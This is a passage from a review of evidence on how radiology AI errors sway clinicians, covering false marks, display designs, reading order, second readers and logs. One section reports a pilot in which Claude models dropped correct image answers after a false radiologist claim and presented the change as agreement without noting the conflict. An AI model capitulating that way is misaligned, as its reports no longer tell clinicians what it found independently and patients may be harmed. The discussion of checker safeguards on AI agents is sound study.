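How a study handles indeterminate images can change which kind of error looks more common. When Baltay and colleagues excluded them, every case of students wrongly following the AI was an omission error. When they counted these images as normal, 247 of 354 such cases (70%) were commission errors, although the students' answers were the same in both analyses.

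The Brown, British and Swedish experiments measured both misses and false positives in clinicians. Misses rose in all three, while false positives rose only in the Brown experiment. An earlier study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, also found that readers missed more cancers when detection software failed to mark them. Readers without the software recognised those cancers 46% of the time, compared with 21% for a separate group who used it.

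Omission errors therefore appear more consistently, but their effect isn't always larger. In the Brown experiment, a false "abnormal" label that would stay on file reduced correct decisions on normal images by about 70%, while a false "normal" label reduced correct decisions on cancers by about 31%. However, the normal images were much harder than the cancers, and only four cancers had a false label.

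In the Swedish study, the AI missed 118 cancers and flagged just 15 healthy women, so readers had far more opportunities for omission errors. When they had AI, readers changed 57 correct positive readings of cancers to negative, and only one correct negative reading of a healthy woman to positive. The difference in opportunities may partly explain why the danger from omission seems much greater in this study.

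In routine screening, by contrast, AI gives false alerts far more often than it misses cancers. Among 10,000 women, the system in the earlier example produced 994 false alerts and missed six cancers. If each false alert raised the chance of recall by 3 percentage points, there would be about 30 extra false recalls. If readers became 32 points less likely to find the cancers that the AI missed, as in the British study, they would miss about two more. That is about 15 healthy women recalled for each additional missed cancer, and which harm is greater overall depends on how much weight a missed cancer is given relative to a false recall.

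Test sets may also understate omission errors, because they usually contain a higher share of abnormal images than clinicians see in practice. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out that people miss more targets when targets are rare. But sensitivity in the MASAI trial was higher with AI, so the cancers AI helps radiologists find can outweigh those it leads them to miss.

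Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' estimates became about 5 points less accurate when the AI's probability of disease was 40 to 60 points too high, and about 2 points more accurate when it was too low by the same amount. However, the AI probably made these errors on different kinds of image. Large overestimates are most likely on images with little sign of disease, where radiologists' own estimates are already low and have little room to improve.

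The evidence doesn't show that either error is more dangerous in general. Hall nevertheless tells radiologists, based on the British study, that false-positive prompts are "comparatively low-risk to your judgment". Given the Brown and Munich results, that advice is unsafe, especially for trainees.

### How radiologists weigh the AI against their own reading

The AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the average opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to them, but didn't make the estimates more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI's predictions were confident that disease was absent and worsened when they were uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

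To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of evidence. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. In the model that fitted best:

**log-odds with AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds without AI**

The evidence from the AI is the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of the disease's usual frequency. Suppose 20% of patients have the disease, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 10%, and the AI wrongly predicts 90%. The radiologist's estimate rises to about 27%. If both weights were 1, it would rise to 80%.

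Radiologists thus gave the AI much less weight than their own reading, which Agarwal and colleagues call "automation neglect". Even a small weight can do harm when the AI is wrong, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments on automation bias. In the example, the false prediction nearly triples the radiologist's estimate, which could trigger another test. The Brown radiologists also saw a plain verdict instead of a probability, and may have given it more weight.

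The second mistake radiologists make in the model is treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same image. This could contribute to false confirmation, as in the pathology experiment. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight overall and still be misled when it makes the same mistake as the radiologist.

These weights describe the average radiologist, but individuals differed. On the two main types of abnormality, 48% of radiologists became more accurate with AI. Across all 15 findings in Yu and colleagues' analysis, the change in a radiologist's specificity ranged from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 3. Some of this range is due to chance. After a correction for chance variation, the probability estimates of the half who benefited most became more accurate by an average of 0.5 points, while those of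 the other half became less accurate by 0.4 points.

Weaker radiologists didn't reliably benefit more from AI. They appeared to benefit more when Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill and improvement on the same patients, because a radiologist who does badly on a case by chance will usually do better the next time, with or without AI. The pattern disappeared when they used different patients for each measurement. A hospital therefore can't use seniority or unaided accuracy to predict which qualified radiologists AI will help. Yu and colleagues suggest testing each radiologist with the actual system on cases like the hospital's own.

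## Changing what the AI displays

Hospitals and vendors can change what an AI system displays more easily than they can change how clinicians read images. They can show fewer marks, add a score or a warning, tell readers how often alerts are wrong, or hide doubtful output. Such a change is worth making if clinicians then make fewer false-positive readings without missing more true findings. None of these changes has clearly met that standard with clinicians reading images, and researchers haven't tested several of them on clinicians.

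| Change | Evidence from clinicians | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate marks | Better overall performance in seven radiologists | Tested, with benefit |
| A cap on marks or a higher threshold | None, only measurements of software | Untested |
| A score beside the finding | No comparison of the same finding with and without its score | Untested |
| An uncertainty display | More trust and faster review | Tested, no clear benefit |
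| Withholding doubtful output | Fewer false positives than with wrong output, but more misses than without AI | Tested, no clear benefit |
| Telling readers how often alerts are false | None | Untested |
| Refusing missing or unsuitable images | None, only measurements of software | Untested |

### Fewer marks

Detection software scores each suspicious region and marks those above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes the lowest-scoring marks, including some on cancers. A cap instead sets a maximum number of marks per woman, however many regions pass the threshold.

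In *Computer-Aided Detection Schemes*, Zheng, Leader and colleagues (2004) used 500 cases with four images each to test a cap. Of these cases, 300 had a malignant mass. The totals below assume that the published rates of false marks apply to all 2,000 images.

| Threshold | Cap of two marks per case | False marks | Masses marked, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | No | 6,600 (3.3 per image) | 291 |
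| 0.565 | No | 800 (0.4) | 237 |
| 0.565 | Yes | 420 (0.21) | 220 |
| 0.36 | Yes | 600 (0.3) | 237 |

Raising the threshold to 0.565 removed about 107 false marks for each mass lost. Adding the cap removed only about 22 more false marks for each additional mass lost.

The last row is the best argument for a cap. With a lower threshold, the capped software marked as many masses as before and made a quarter fewer false marks. However, it more often marked a mass on only some views, and the share of individual mass regions it marked fell from 66.1% to 61.4%. This could matter because Nishikawa's readers rejected correct marks more often when the marks appeared on only one view.

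These figures describe the software's marks and don't measure how readers respond to them. To estimate the effect on patients roughly, suppose the cap (at the 0.565 threshold) changed the marks by the same amount for 10,000 women at screening, 60 of whom have cancer. Healthy women's mammograms would have about 7,600 fewer false marks. At one false recall per 250 marks, as in Freer and Ulissey's clinic, that would prevent about 30 false recalls. At one per 93, the rate that would account for Fenton's results, it would prevent about 80.

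Three or four cancers would also lose their marks. That does harm only if the radiologist would have missed the cancer alone but accepted the mark. If radiologists miss one cancer in five without help, and accept 30% of correct marks on those, as Nishikawa's readers did, the expected loss is:

**60 × 17/300 × 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.2 cancers**

This estimate probably overstates the cap's benefit. Radiologists would have dismissed many of the low-scoring marks anyway, and the masses that lose their marks may be harder to see than most. The cap may also remove fewer false marks in screening, because a normal mammogram can keep two false marks, while a cancer marked on two views takes both permitted marks and leaves none for false ones.

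Newer systems involve the same trade-off between missed cancers and false flags. In the 2025 study by Taib and colleagues, the AI flagged 282 of 318 cancers at the developer's cut-off of 10. It flagged 293 at a cut-off of 4.5, where its specificity matched that of human readers. At 10 rather than 4.5, the AI missed 11 more cancers but, by calculation, raised about 72 fewer false flags, or six to seven fewer per additional missed cancer. If cancer were as rare as it is in screening, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would remove nearly 800 false flags per additional missed cancer, although the study's test cases were harder than ordinary mammograms.

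Raising the AI's alert threshold may barely change the share of alerts that are false. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined thresholds at which AI would clear some screening mammograms and leave the rest to radiologists. Between 98% and 99% of the AI's positives were false at every threshold considered, including one that cleared about half of the mammograms. Radiologists would have fewer alerts to reject but would need to be just as sceptical of each one.

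The best evidence that readers benefit from fewer false marks is still *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001), the experiment described earlier in which the most accurate marks improved radiologists' performance. Its main results are for overall performance, so they don't establish that radiologists would recall fewer healthy women. Marks as accurate as those require a better detector, because raising the threshold of an existing one would also lower its sensitivity.

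The radiologists' detection of masses depended more on the number of false marks, while their detection of calcifications depended more on the software's sensitivity. This suggests raising the threshold for masses first. However, in a survey by Warren and colleagues, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications. In the double-reading experiment described earlier, though, readers corrected false marks on large, harmless calcifications far more often than those on benign masses. Removing false calcification marks, which seem to annoy readers most, may therefore save time without preventing many false recalls.

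### Scores and uncertainty warnings

Low scores may have reassured the British and Swedish mammogram readers, but none of the experiments showed clinicians the same false mark with and without its score.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 40 radiographers, who take X-ray images and sometimes interpret them, and 54 students to look for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants first judged each image alone, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy overall but not when the AI was wrong, so showing the percentage did not make wrong advice harmless. Because every diagnosis came with a percentage, the effect of the number itself remains unknown.

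A numerical risk estimate might also affect some decisions more than others. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrong estimates affected residents' management decisions more than the BI-RADS categories they assigned. Residents may take a percentage risk as a direct indication of what to do. Showing a category instead might weaken that effect, but the study didn't compare the two formats.

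Showing ambiguous AI output can be worse than showing none. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, optometrists agreed with the reference standard in 81% of 300 responses without AI. Agreement was 75% with an ambiguous AI diagnosis and 68% when the display also included a segmentation, which outlines the structures the AI has identified. Excluding three cases of one eye condition made the difference between no AI and the diagnosis alone non-significant. These figures also combine false findings with other errors.

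An uncertainty display is meant to make clinicians trust wrong output less and correct output more. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of infected areas on spinal MRI scans. When the display included uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Residents' trust rose the most, from 2.8 to 3.7. These averages show no increase in caution, and the display did harm if trust also rose where the outlines were wrong.

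A warning may work better if it gives a reason. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell et al., 2026) describes a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer from a man's questionnaire data. The paper's method rated the prediction as highly uncertain and traced much of the uncertainty to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist responded that doctors would need to know how much the man smoked. In a user study, medical experts were less confident in wrong predictions when they saw such explanations than when they saw uncertainty scores alone. This is promising, but the example uses a table of patient data, and an image system would have to point to something equally useful to check.

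Heatmaps have had mixed results in protecting against wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists followed the AI's wrong breast categories 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them, though the session with heatmaps always came last.

Many comparisons of displays don't address false findings. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* tested outlines, heatmaps and both together on chest radiographs. Trainees' average sensitivity was 68.2% with outlines, 70.3% with heatmaps and 71.5% with both. Three of the five readers liked the combined display best, although it scored highest for visual fatigue. Neither result shows which display makes a false mark easiest to reject. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* included false boxes but restricted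 its main analysis to correct ones.

### Withholding doubtful output

Agarwal's team found that uncertain AI predictions made radiologists' estimates less accurate, so an obvious remedy is to hide those predictions. If a system only marks suspicious regions, hiding its least certain marks without comment is the same as raising the threshold for marking a region. Telling the clinician that the AI has withheld something is different, because the clinician may infer something from the message.

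In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested such a message on 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients with severe breathing problems. The clinicians saw each patient's chest radiograph, test results and history, and decided whether to treat each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

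Clinicians first judged three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the clinicians to one of two displays for six more cases. One display gave the AI's score from 0 to 100 for every condition, including wrong scores. The other replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover the conditions whose scores the second display withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
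|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores returned false positives to their level without AI, but misses stayed about 11 percentage points higher than without AI, a statistically significant difference. Compared with showing the wrong scores, withholding them reduced false positives by 14 points and left misses almost unchanged. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on AI confidence, cites the comparison with no AI as evidence that deferral relocates error instead of removing it. This is only partly right, because the extra misses appear only in that comparison.

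Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions that still had scores. A general reluctance to treat doesn't fit the results well, because it should have pushed false positives below the level without AI. The signal detection formulas give a *d′* of about 0.7 without AI, 0.1 with wrong scores and 0.4 with the message. So the clinicians seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment, though the confidence intervals are wide and the cases without AI always came first.

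Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one at work, misses were 13 points higher with the message than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group included more physicians.

The experiment was also a best case for withholding, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. About 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, which may be low when it mistakes a nipple shadow for a nodule. *OmniMed-Jev* cites two studies finding that models "rarely abstain where it matters clinically". The false findings that such a system still displayed would be the ones it was confident about, and clinicians might trust them more because they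 know it hides doubtful output.

PRAIM used a form of withholding in routine screening. Its software showed neither a "normal" tag nor an alert on the middle group of mammograms. The study compared this only with screening without AI, so it did not test whether showing a score or mark on those mammograms would have worked better or worse.

Limiting AI to some cases may make little difference to accuracy. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists working alone had an 83.0% probability of ranking a case that needed recall above one that didn't. This rose to 84.0% with AI on every case and 84.3% with AI only in uncertain cases. The last two figures are too close to favour either approach, and neither measures false recalls directly.

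A more radical plan lets the AI decide alone when it is certain and sends every other mammogram to two radiologists. RSNA reported in 2025 that this would cut radiologists' reading workload to 61.9% of its usual level. Subtracting cancers from recalls gives 17.0 false recalls per 1,000 women under the plan and 17.2 with standard double reading, so the plan saves work but barely changes the number of false recalls. Radiologists might also become more willing to recall women if they knew the AI was uncertain about every mammogram they saw.

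### Telling readers how often alerts are false

A warning about the AI's errors is easy to display, but it matters which figure the warning gives. The system in the earlier screening example has a specificity of 90%, yet about 95% of its alerts are false. A radiologist deciding whether to believe an alert needs to know how many alerts are false, and might be misled by the specificity alone.

Kunar and Watson tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. In the first, half the participants read that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes could make them miss a cancer. The two groups made similar numbers of errors. But the warning was about missed cancers, so it gave participants little reason to doubt a box on normal tissue.

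The second experiment used much stronger wording. One group read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored, while the other read that the boxes had accurately predicted where the cancer was and should be used. Compared with the second group, the warned group made fewer false alarms on normal images with boxes, missed fewer cancers outside the box, and found about as many cancers inside it. When cancers appeared on only 10% of images instead of half, the warning again reduced false alarms and preserved the benefit of correct boxes, but it no longer reduced misses.

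A hospital would want fewer false positives with no loss of true ones, but the warning may not explain the whole difference. The comparison group was told to use the boxes, and no group read neutral instructions, so the encouragement may have raised false positives as much as the warning lowered them. A hospital is also unlikely to buy software and then tell its radiologists to ignore it.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three further experiments on warnings and on how an AI's error percentage is presented. It concludes that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions. The researchers invented the diseases and the tissue images to rule out prior knowledge, so participants had no expertise to rely on when they doubted the AI. Radiologists have that expertise, and might need the warning less or make better use of it.

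A notice that 95% of alerts are false could also encourage radiologists to dismiss true alerts, as Nishikawa's readers did with most correct marks. A test on radiologists would need enough true alerts to detect this. The strongest evidence for disclosing error rates comes from the Brown group's mock jurors, who judged a radiologist less harshly after learning that half of the AI's alerts were false. Disclosure might make radiologists less afraid to reject an alert, but the jurors were judging a lawsuit, so the study did not test how disclosure affects image reading.

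### Refusing missing or unsuitable images

A system can also refuse to report when the image is missing, blank or of the wrong type. Software can check for this before a clinician sees anything, so no one has to be persuaded to reject a fluent description of disease. The check can prevent mirages that arise because no usable image reached the model, but it can't prevent errors on valid images. The system can still misread a nipple shadow or dense breast tissue as a finding, mark unremarkable tissue, or ignore the image and produce a mirage.

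The detectors and retrained models described earlier removed most mirages from blank images but were less reliable with images from the right field. Wang and colleagues tested a different method, which compresses an image into a small set of features and then tries to rebuild the original. If the rebuilt image differs greatly, the original is probably unlike those the system learned from. They fed chest radiographs to systems trained on retinal scans or blood cells, and also tried less obvious mismatches. Across all their tests, the method detected unfamiliar inputs 11% to 97% better than a standard approach that combines several models. But a system trained on retinal scans can easily reject a chest radiograph, and the tests did not include the harder case of the right kind of image from the wrong patient.

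Poor image quality is a less obvious reason for the AI to refuse an image. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its advice didn't improve the operators' decisions about biopsy. The review recommends checking image quality and refusing unsupported images. A quality check might prevent some false findings on real images, but it would need to detect poor views without rejecting too many useful ones.

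Researchers also need to test how clinicians respond to a refusal. Jabbour's experiment suggests that they may mistake a vague deferral for a negative finding. A message such as "No image received" is less likely to be misread that way, because clinicians can see why the AI refused and what to do next.

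## Changing the order of reading, the second reader and the record

A hospital that can't change what an AI system displays can still choose when the radiologist sees the output, who else reads the image and what is kept on record. Reading order has the longest history. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for the ImageChecker describes the software approved in 1998 as marking regions for the radiologist's attention only after the initial reading.

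Having radiologists read the mammogram before they see the software's marks was meant to catch oversights. A radiologist who has already searched the whole image can't skip the areas that the software leaves unmarked. This order does less to counter false marks. The radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study followed it, and the marks still led to roughly 146 false recalls in a year.

The requirement also applies to particular products, not to AI in general. In March 2017, the FDA approved software from iCAD that radiologists use while reading breast tomosynthesis. It detects up to five suspicious densities and blends them into a two-dimensional image for the radiologist to view. For makers of newer detection software, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) lists the timing of the output and the number of marks among the factors to consider in study design.

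Concurrent reading is attractive because it saves time. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, cites several studies in which concurrent reading was faster than reading first and checking the software afterwards, and performance was only slightly worse. Many of those studies compared the two methods on only one task.

### A recorded first reading

The most direct test of reading order in clinicians used X-rays of dogs. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 images for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional answer for every finding, then saw the output and could revise their answers. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and added a red flag at 60% or above.

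| | AI shown from the start | Recorded reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings called present | 71% | 65% |
| Absent findings called present, AI wrongly flagged them | 41% | 36% |
| Absent findings called present, AI correctly left them unflagged | 4% | 6% |
| False-positive rate, all findings | 8% | 9% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |

(The second and third rows cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree.)

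The radiologists who read the images first accepted fewer false flags, but the difference of five percentage points is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. They also reported more absent findings that the AI had correctly left unflagged. The AI correctly leaves a finding unflagged far more often than it raises a false flag, which may be why their overall false-positive rate was no lower. This AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so anything that made them rely on it less also led to some errors.

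A comparison around the 60% cut-off gives stronger evidence that reading order changes the influence of a flag. Findings with AI confidence of 60% to 65% were flagged and those at 55% to 59% were not, though the AI's assessment was nearly the same. Radiologists who saw the AI output from the start called 20% of the unflagged findings and 48% of the flagged ones present. Those who read the image first called 25% and 40% present. In the researchers' statistical model, the jump at the cut-off was 24 points for radiologists who saw the output from the start and 11 for those who read first, a significant difference.

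The radiologists rarely changed an answer once they had recorded it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and in 47 of these they added a finding that the AI had flagged. They had initially rejected an estimated 450 flagged findings, so they later accepted roughly one in ten of these. Fogliato and colleagues found that reading the image before seeing the AI's result reduced agreement with the AI, whether or not the AI was right.

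The extra step added no measurable time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but reading times varied so much between radiologists that the study could have missed a substantial delay. Another limitation is that the reference standard was a majority vote among 10 to 13 radiologists, on images chosen partly because radiologists disagreed about them.

Studies of human patients suggest that reading an image before seeing the AI's result does not consistently protect clinicians from accepting a false finding. The pathologists in Browning's study appear to have kept nearly all their benign diagnoses after a false alert. The physicians in "Care to Explain?" and the radiologists in PRAIM also looked at the image first, but they often accepted the AI's false finding.

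### Marks that appear on request

Software can also hide its marks until the reader asks about a particular spot. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes two experiments in which Trafton Drew and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among Ls and badly formed Ts. In the first, 30 students saw the marks from the start and were much less likely to find a target the software had missed, especially when only 10% of images contained a target.

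In the second experiment, 31 other students saw the software's opinion only after clicking on a region. The software's misses no longer affected them. Its opinion gave a small but significant benefit when targets were rare, and none when half the images contained a target.

This result supports the idea that hiding marks keeps people searching. We can learn little from it about false marks on normal images, because a well-formed T is easy to recognise once found, whereas a radiologist may look straight at a dense patch and still not know whether it is cancer. The students also lacked the experience that lets a radiologist dismiss a lymph node at a glance. Drew and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

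*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes two laboratory experiments with mammograms. People who searched first and then saw the software's marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms. When participants could choose whether to consult the software, few did. Making the marks optional in a clinic might therefore reduce the harm from false marks mainly because fewer readers would look at them.

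Radiologists benefited from marks on request in a Dutch study by Rianne Hupse and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms, 80 of them with cancer, once with ordinary prompts and once with marks that appeared only when they clicked on a suspicious region. With marks on request, sensitivity was 91%, compared with 84% with prompts, and overall performance, which also takes false positives into account, was better too.

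The readers clicked on few regions, so they saw fewer false marks. But the marks they requested came with a suspicion score, unlike the ordinary prompts, so the score may have produced some of the benefit.

With this design, the radiologist also never has to dismiss a false mark on tissue that nobody would suspect. The remaining false marks appear where the radiologist already has a doubt, and they may confirm a mistake, as they often did for Du-Crow and colleagues' novices. Because the software shows a mark only after a click, it can't point out a cancer that the radiologist never noticed.

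### Making the reader commit or pause

Clinicians can read the image before seeing the AI's marks, or see the marks only when they ask for them. Both are forms of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick judgment so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose.

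Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment on AI advice with 199 laypeople. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so radiologists with a long worklist might look for ways around them.

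Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Fogliato and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with laypeople in which deciding first improved predictions only slightly or not at all.

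Fogliato's experiment is the closest imaging trial with clinicians. It tested only the version in which people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and its estimate of the effect on false findings is imprecise. Baltay and colleagues also had their students tick visible features, give a diagnosis and rate their confidence before the AI's answer appeared. Every student did this in the AI session, so we can't tell from the experiment whether this step helped.

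### When a second person helps

A second reader protects a patient best when they haven't seen the false finding. ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists first read without AI, shows how much an independent opinion helps. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is their product.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after discussion | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
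|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI alone | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and two radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Screening found cancer in about 1% of the women flagged only by the AI, and in nearly 10% of those whom one radiologist had also flagged independently. The 1% figure is probably too low, because the conference dismissed over 95% of the women flagged only by the AI, and some of them may have had cancer. Even so, a radiologist who reads without the AI seems to filter out its false findings very well.

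Agreement between two radiologists was worth much less, at 14 cancers per 1,000. People tend to suspect the same harmless tissue, so their mistakes overlap. This matters even before anyone sees an AI mark. If *q* is the chance that a reader accepts a given false mark, and two readers decide separately, the average chance that both accept is:

**mean of *q*² = (mean of *q*)² + variance of *q***

Suppose half of the false marks are on convincing look-alikes that each reader accepts 50% of the time, and half are on obvious errors that each accepts 2% of the time. Each reader then accepts 26% of the false marks overall. Both readers accept 12.5% of them, rather than the roughly 7% given by multiplying 26% by 26%, because a mark that fools one reader is more likely to fool the other. Showing both readers the same mark makes this worse if it raises *q* for both.

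Second readers who see the first opinion let many mistakes through. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader, human or AI, wrongly marked a cancer-free breast in 394 readings, and the second reader kept 201 of these errors (51%). When the first reader had correctly cleared the breast, the second reader added a false finding in only 55 of 998 readings (6%). The breasts with false marks were no doubt harder to judge, so the marks account for only part of this difference.

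Arbitration, in which further readers settle disputed cases, can help if those readers have new information. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitration removed most of the false recalls and left specificity about the same as with two human readers. About half of the cases arbitrated with AI included earlier mammograms, and in 60% of those the arbiters said the earlier images had changed their decision. Such changes aren't always right, as earlier mammograms were also available for three-quarters of the cancers that the AI flagged and the arbiters dismissed.

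The work moves to the arbiters. Arbitrations rose by 53% in Warren's study and by 60% in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, another British study from 2026. Total reading time still fell, by about 40% and 32% respectively, because the AI had replaced a human reader on nearly every case. The 40% estimate assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

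Outside screening, a radiologist usually has to ask for a second opinion. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Having radiologists answer first could therefore make them more independent of the AI but also less likely to consult anyone else.

### Software as the checker

A second piece of software that checks the first can also give up a correct answer, though a hospital might prefer it to a human checker because software doesn't get tired. Roy and colleagues tested four versions of the language model Claude on 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each version first answered from the image alone, then received a false claim, either from an image-analysis tool it could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

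The most advanced version, Claude Opus 5, abandoned 1 of 13 correct answers when the claim came from the tool and 10 of 13 when it came from the supposed radiologist. The least advanced abandoned most of its correct answers either way. Committing to an answer first did little to protect these models from the attributed claim.

The models' written reasons rarely mentioned the conflict. In one case, Opus 5 first described a diaphragm with a normal dome shape. After reading the false claim, it reported that the shape was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A clinician who saw only the second answer would take it for independent confirmation.

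This was a small pilot, and the two kinds of claim differed in more than their source, because the model always received the radiologist's sentence but received the tool's claim only if it called the tool. Even so, a hospital that wants a language model to check a radiologist's report should probably withhold the report until the model has answered, and then compare the two with ordinary software instead of asking the model to reconsider.

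Other checkers examine what an AI system is about to write in the record. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents simulated office work, such as recording whether a finding had reached the referring doctor. Many cases included a plausible but misleading document.

| Safeguard | Tasks with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
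| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a language-model checker | 13.2% |

The full set of safeguards removed about a third of the serious errors. It also blocked 595 actions, but only 191 (32%) of them would have been wrong. Using a more powerful model as the checker did not reduce errors further in the two agents tested.

The rules can confirm that a cited report exists and belongs to the right examination, but not that a plausible statement is medically true. The test contained only text, so it doesn't show whether such a checker would stop another AI's false report of a nodule on a real radiograph. The checker would have no basis for rejecting the claim unless another document contradicted it.

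Software that proofreads finished reports has the same blind spot and also raises false alarms. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tested three versions of a proofreader on 1,000 reports. The single-prompt version flagged 192 reports for human review, and 6.3% of its alerts were real errors. A version that re-examined its own alerts flagged 88, and 15.9% were real. Both found 12 to 14 errors per 1,000 reports.

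Real errors are rare, so most alerts from the better version were still false, as most screening alerts are. If a radiologist leaves an invented nodule in both the findings and the summary, the report is internally consistent, so a proofreader that never sees the image has no inconsistency to flag.

### Training, warnings and logs

Hardly any of the usual advice on training and monitoring has experimental support in clinicians. In the randomised comparison described earlier, telling second readers that the first opinion came from AI raised their correction rate. All of these readers also had a 30-minute practice session and a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors, so it is unknown whether this training helped.

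Warnings have been tested better, but on laypeople. Kunar and Watson's strong warning reduced false alarms. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, a 2024 experiment with medically untrained participants, varied the software's accuracy and whether people knew about it, and concluded that knowing made their decisions worse. The wording and the task evidently matter, so a hospital shouldn't assume that telling radiologists the error rate is harmless.

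Much of the remaining advice rests on experience and general psychology. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 paper, acknowledges that direct evidence from breast imaging workflows is limited. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends that radiologists read the image before opening the AI output, learn to notice when they are speeding up, and write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or let it overrule them. Pesapane expects a year of these notes to show where a tool fails in a particular department.

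A log like this would help find the AI's common errors, such as repeated marks on nipple shadows, but it can miss the most harmful ones. When a radiologist accepts a false finding, there is no disagreement to log unless the radiologist recorded a different answer beforehand.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) illustrates the problem using routine scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with 84.1% of the AI's positive results, but that figure alone doesn't show how many accepted results were false or how many rejected ones were true. Radiologists' average rate of diagnosing an embolism rose from 10.5% before the AI was introduced to 12.1% afterwards, which could mean more clots found, more false diagnoses or a change in the patients.

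Logs may also change behaviour. Bernstein and colleagues found slightly more needless CT requests when the AI result would be kept on file, and radiologists may fear that a log of disagreements will be used against them in court.

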